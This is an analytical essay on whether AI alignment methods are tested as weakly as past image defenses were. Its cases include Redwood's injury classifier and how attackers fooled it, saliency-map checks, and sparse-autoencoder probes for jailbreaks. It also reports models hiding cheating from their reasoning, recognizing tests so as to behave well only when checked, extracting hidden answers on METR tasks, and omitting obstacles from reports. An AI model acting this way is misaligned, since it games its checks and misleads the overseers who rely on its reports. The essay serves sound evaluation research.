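The simplest way to depend less on a robust reward model is to optimize against it less. In best-of-*n* sampling, the main system writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. If the system gives a certain misleading answer with probability *q*, the chance that this answer is among the *n* is at most *n* × *q*. When *n* is 100, a misleading answer that the system gives once in a million times therefore reaches the user at most once in 10,000 times. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, because every training step makes a misleading answer more common if the reward model scores it highly.

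Best-of-*n* sampling gives no protection against common flaws, however. If 5% of answers contain something the reward model overrates, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one of them. Each reply also takes *n* times as much compute. FAR.AI suggests training a model to imitate the selected answers, which would avoid most of the extra compute.

Pure imitation removes nearly all of the pressure on the helper, but the resulting system is little better than the people it copies. This is a serious drawback because developers want AI systems to do things that people can't. To go beyond human examples, developers have to train the system further against some judge, on work where people are less able to notice the judge's mistakes.

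Developers can also keep the helper out of training and use it only for a final check, but then they have to be willing to discard a system that fails. Using several different helpers makes it less likely that one trick gets past them all, but an attack that fools one helper can also fool others, and an attacker can combine tricks aimed at each.

Alternatively, when developers find that the main system has exploited the reward model, they can correct the reward model, return the main system to an earlier version and train it again. The reward model then only has to avoid being exploited in the same way twice, and the final system doesn't keep what it learned from the exploit. However, developers have to notice the exploit and repeat much of the training.

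Wang and colleagues tested random audits during training. For some answers, a more accurate judge replaced the reward model's score and added a penalty if the original score had been much too high. Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones. With the expected penalty held constant, auditing 20% of answers instead of 2% raised the trained system's win rate in comparisons by about 4 percentage points. When the audits targeted only suspicious-looking answers, the system showed an early sign of learning to stay just under the threshold for an audit. Random audits avoid that problem, but they still require a judge more reliable than the reward model, and there may be no such judge for work beyond human ability.

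## Are alignment methods being published and overturned in the same way?

Researchers have published some alignment methods after weak tests, and harder tests have then overturned the main claim. But the researchers who proposed the method, or others invested in it, have sometimes run the harder test themselves, which designers of image defenses rarely did. The results are also less clear, because alignment researchers often have no agreed right answer to test against.

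The unlearning methods and fine-tuning safeguards described earlier resemble the image defenses most closely. The cases below test whether the comparison also holds for a text filter trained on attacks and two techniques for looking inside a model. These cases are well known partly because the methods did poorly on harder tests, so we can't use them to estimate how often alignment methods fail.

### Redwood's injury classifier

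In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, tried adversarial training on a problem meant to resemble alignment. The goal was to avoid even a single catastrophic failure in use. The paper used injuries in fiction as a stand-in for catastrophes. A language model continued stories, and a classifier had to reject every continuation in which someone got hurt.

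Redwood hired people to find descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss, then trained it on what they found. At first they worked unaided. Later a program paraphrased their earlier successes, and finally they got a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. Redwood also set the threshold so that the classifier rejected a continuation even when it gave a low probability of injury.

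After this training, the attackers needed about twice as long to find a failure, 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool and 44 instead of 20 without it. The classifier did no worse on ordinary text. Redwood announced the results in May 2022 in an upbeat blog post.

Four months later, Daniel Ziegler of Redwood published a correction, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Ziegler, 2022). He wrote that the team had fallen well short of its goal and regretted giving a misleading impression. The cautious threshold had cut the injury rate in randomly sampled continuations from about 2.4% to a few in 100,000, but adversarial training had not reduced it further. A colleague had also used the team's tool to build a blatant failure in about 40 minutes. In that example, a gentle garden scene continued with a man's eyes exploding and him dying instantly, and the classifier put the probability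 of an injury at 0.10%.

The classifier had not even learned to catch the kind of attack it was trained on. The team had collected about 6,000 adversarial examples, and people had labeled 79% of the tool-assisted ones in the training set as injurious. For more than 99% of similar examples held back for testing, the classifier put the probability of injury below 50%. Ziegler blamed this partly on the small models the team had used.

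He also suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier detecting signs of the team's own attacks. Attackers had found simple tricks and repeated them, and Redwood had updated the model only once while they were using the final tool. Like many results for image defenses, the doubled search times therefore measured resistance only to a familiar kind of attack.

A reader, Quintin Pope, replied that GPT-3 recognized the injury in the garden scene when told to read the text step by step. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, answered that this was unsurprising, because the team had built the example to fool a different model. To compare the two models, someone would have to attack GPT-3 with the same tools. His answer is also the argument for adaptive attacks. Still, Pope was right that reasoning before answering might help, as OpenAI's later experiments on reasoning models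 showed.

Ziegler still considered adversarial training one of the most promising routes to very reliable systems. He didn't think the project had shown that the method fails, because several of the team's choices could explain the result. The team had paid attackers for examples that the classifier rated as safe, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the training data included few blatant injuries. The task was also a poor stand-in for the catastrophes that worried Redwood, such as a model hacking a data center. A weak model could let an injury through because it misunderstood the story, but a model skilled enough to hack a data center would presumably understand what it was doing, so training might more easily teach it not to.

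This defense is reasonable, but if the task was the wrong one for testing the method, a success wouldn't have counted for much either. Redwood moved to simpler tasks that a program could check automatically, and later to other research.

### Saliency maps that ignored the model

The highlighting in Redwood's tool came from older research on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affected a model's answer. If a classifier labels a photograph "husky" and the map highlights the snow, the developer learns that the model relies on the background.

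The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the label's score with respect to each pixel, the same quantity that attackers use. These maps tend to look noisy. Guided backpropagation, introduced in 2014, discards negative values on the way back through the network and gives much cleaner pictures. People judged such methods largely by eye, and a map that neatly traced a dog seemed to show that the model had based its label on the dog.

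Adebayo and colleagues, including Gilmer and Goodfellow, tested whether saliency maps depended on the model at all (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should change the map. For example, if a classifier computes 3 times one pixel minus 1 times another, its gradient map is (3, −1). Changing the weights to 0.2 and 0.9 changes the map to (0.2, 0.9). A method that gives the same map in both cases can't be describing what the model learned.

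Adebayo and colleagues randomized whole networks, all at once or progressively, and also single layers. In another test they trained a model on shuffled labels, so it could learn nothing true about what the pictures showed. Guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps barely changed when the researchers randomized the network's higher layers. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces similar outlines.

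*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested saliency methods fully passed the check. For a handwritten zero, most methods gave similar maps whether the model had been trained on real labels or random ones. The check came almost four years after guided backpropagation was introduced. It required no new technique, and anyone with a saliency method and a network could have run it in an afternoon.

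*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) then criticized the check itself, arguing that the result depends on the images used. When an image contains only a handwritten digit on a black background, even a random network responds mainly to the digit, so a faithful map of that network will show the digit too. The paper therefore created images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained model and produced a clearly different map for a random one. Plain gradients also passed, so the check gave no reason to prefer one method over the other.

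The reply refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. It doesn't show that the maps are accurate for ordinary photographs, where, as the paper acknowledges, nobody knows the correct map. The measurements can also conflict. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* notes that some similarity scores distinguished the trained model's maps from the random model's even when the two looked almost the same. The developers of a saliency method can therefore still dispute what the test measured, while the designers of a broken image defense usually could not.

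### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a more ambitious attempt to explain a model. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, each *d*ᵢ is a fixed direction the SAE learned in training, and *f*ᵢ measures how strongly that direction is present. Researchers hoped that each direction would match one concept a person could name, such as "legal language" or "deception". If so, they could list the concepts a model was using.

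Early results in 2023 prompted a lot of research. But as *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* points out, most studies judged SAEs by indirect measures, such as how accurately the SAEs reproduced the original activations. Few compared them with standard methods on a useful task.

An SAE can produce a good reconstruction even when its dictionary contains the wrong concepts. Suppose a model uses two directions, "north" and "east", but the SAE learns "northeast" and "northwest". It can still reproduce every location exactly, although neither entry matches a direction the model uses. Training an SAE to use few entries is supposed to prevent this. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether it does in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using artificial data whose true features they had chosen. Three of four leading types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation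 in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

### Google DeepMind tests its own tool

By then, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already lost much of its enthusiasm for SAEs. It had been one of the groups most invested in them, and had released a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team published mostly negative results. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already outperform existing methods at something useful.

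The team chose to test detection of harmful intent in a user's request, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. The rival method was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available. It multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. The SAE versions did the same with only one or a few dictionary entries.

The SAEs should have had an advantage on unfamiliar requests. A probe that uses every activation can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, while one that relies on a few real concepts should not. The team therefore trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks it had left out of training. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the words in a dangerous question.

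| Method | Examples like those in training | Unfamiliar requests and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| One SAE entry | poor, even on the training examples | much worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE entries | good | clearly worse than the linear probe |

Smith and colleagues suspected that the original SAEs had been trained on too few conversations, so they trained new ones on chat data and adapted the old ones. This closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

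They also found a flaw in a common way to score SAEs, which is to average the interpretability of the dictionary's entries. Suppose 990 of 1,000 entries are easy to interpret but each is active on only one word in 1,000, while the other ten make no sense and are each active on half of all words. The dictionary would score 99%, even though about five of the six entries active on a typical word make no sense. Weighting each entry by how often it is active would reveal the problem.

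The result has limits. SAEs had helped the team find accidental clues in the data, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and the team removed these clues before the comparison. Otherwise, a linear probe might have learned them and done worse on unfamiliar requests. The team also couldn't tell why the SAEs failed. The model may not represent "harmful intent" as a single concept, in which case even an SAE that works properly could lack a feature for it.

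The linear probe's near-perfect score warrants the same caution as any early defense result. The unfamiliar jailbreaks came from a fixed list, and nobody in this experiment designed a prompt to fool the probe.

The team also based its decision on reports from other groups, which had been similarly disappointed when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behavior. SAEs had succeeded mostly on narrow tasks. Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably overinvested in SAEs, and made basic research on them a lower priority. In December 2025 the team described its new approach as "pragmatic interpretability", which meant starting from a specific safety problem, measuring progress on a task with a checkable result, and trying simple methods before complicated ones.

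SAEs still have defenders, including some of the people who reported these failures. Smith and colleagues kept them as a tool for exploring unexplained behavior, and thought a recent variant, the Matryoshka SAE, had made real progress on some known flaws. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* argues that future SAEs may be useful even if current ones aren't, so a researcher with a promising idea can reasonably keep working on them. That is a fair argument for some further research, but it would not have justified making SAEs the center of the field. Smith and colleagues thought that made sense only while SAEs might transform everything else.

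### A measure that improved while cheating did not

Researchers had no direct way to measure understanding, so they judged SAEs by their reconstructions. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon gives a clearer example of a substitute measure failing, because in that case someone also measured the underlying problem.

Cheng quotes the report's results for the small training run described in the previous section. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating rose by 26%, and the share that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

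We can roughly compare these figures by assuming the model cheated 100 times in a sample at the start and 126 times in a sample of the same size at the end.

| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | −10% |
| Cheating not mentioned | 11 | 46 | about four times as much |
| All cheating | 100 | 126 | +26% |

The totals are only illustrative, because Google measured signs of cheating and did not count every case. But they show that the simplest measure, counting words such as "hack", could badly mislead a developer by making the problem appear to shrink by more than half. Even counting admitted cases would have made it appear to improve slightly.

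Defensive distillation similarly misled its designers, who counted failed attacks, until Carlini and Wagner measured how much an input had to change to fool the network. Google could also check more than the misleading measure, because a solution to a programming task contains evidence of how the model produced it. Developers have no such evidence for many of their questions, such as whether a model would behave differently if nobody were checking.

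### When a model recognizes the test

That question matters more as models get better at recognizing tests. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning "metagaming" when it goes beyond the situation in the prompt to consider oversight or scoring. For example, a model asked to run a company's accounts might recognize that the company is fictional and reason that someone is probably grading the model's honesty. OpenAI found that metagaming increased during training and appeared in ability tests and games as well as alignment tests.

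Recognizing a test does no harm by itself, but it makes a good score harder to interpret, because the model may behave well in general or only when it detects a test.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is well behaved and a 50% chance that it misbehaves in one of every ten situations it takes to be real. The badly behaved version acts perfectly whenever it recognizes a test. The model then passes all 50 of its tests.

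| Share of tests the model recognizes | Chance that a badly behaved model passes all 50 | Remaining chance that the model is badly behaved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 8% | 7% |
| 90% | 61% | 38% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

The score is perfect in every row. The developer can be nearly certain that the model is well behaved if it never recognizes a test, but learns nothing from the 50 tests if it always does. Running more tests helps in the middle rows but not in the last one.

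This bears on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI found that the model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests but showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that similar scores therefore mean developers are losing ground. The system card doesn't establish that the model behaves worse when it fails to recognize a test, so his conclusion goes further than the evidence. But he is right that the two models' scores aren't equally reassuring. In the example, a rise in recognition from 50% to 90% leaves the score unchanged but increases the remaining doubt from 7% to 38%.

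Bad results on honesty are easier to trust than good ones, because there is no obvious reason for a model to act less honestly when it recognizes a test. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work, and this finding probably reflects a real fault.

Tests of ability have a related problem. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR warned that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Counting such a solution as a success overstates the model's skill, while counting it as a failure may understate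 what the model could have done without cheating.

The image researchers' remedy, a stronger attack, doesn't carry over directly. An image classifier gives the same answer to an altered picture in a test as in a real attack. If a model recognizes tests, the tester has to make the test look real as well as find worse behavior. Zimmermann and colleagues' idea of planting a known fault still applies, because it shows whether a test can find a problem that is definitely there.

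### Who ran the harder test?

The best evidence against the comparison with image defenses is who did the testing. The table includes one image defense for reference.

| Method | Who ran the harder test | Time after the original results |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | other researchers | 8 months |
| Guided backpropagation | other researchers | almost 4 years |
| Injury classifier | the original team | 4 months |
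| Sparse autoencoders | among others, a team that had built and released many | about 18 months |

Redwood and Google DeepMind both published informal posts with results that made their own earlier work look less valuable. Smith and colleagues described the material in their post as unsuited to a paper. The informal format may have made it easier to avoid the pressure for positive results that academic authors face. Another possible reason, though only a guess, is that neither organization depends on conference papers the way a university group does.

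These examples probably make the field look more candid than it is, because a team that finds its method doesn't work and tells nobody leaves no post to cite. An obvious check can also go unrun for years when a method produces attractive pictures and nobody has a particular reason to doubt them, as happened with saliency maps.

Some researchers have started to design tests that their own methods can clearly fail. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of doing whatever reward models rate highly, including things people wouldn't want. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three found it, with methods that included searching the training data, trying to trick the model into revealing its goal, and using SAEs. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed to find it.

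A blind exercise like this avoids several of the problems above. The organizers know the right answer, so a team can't succeed with a story that is merely plausible. The investigators don't know what fault was planted, so they can't tune their methods to it, as designers of image defenses could tune theirs to a known attack. The SAEs were useful here, in the kind of open-ended search for which Smith and colleagues still recommended them.

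Four teams and one model are a small sample, and the test was easier than a real investigation. Anthropic had planted the goal partly through documents in the training data, which the successful teams could search. If a goal arose by accident, the training data might contain no such documents. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas a company auditing its own model has to decide when to stop looking.
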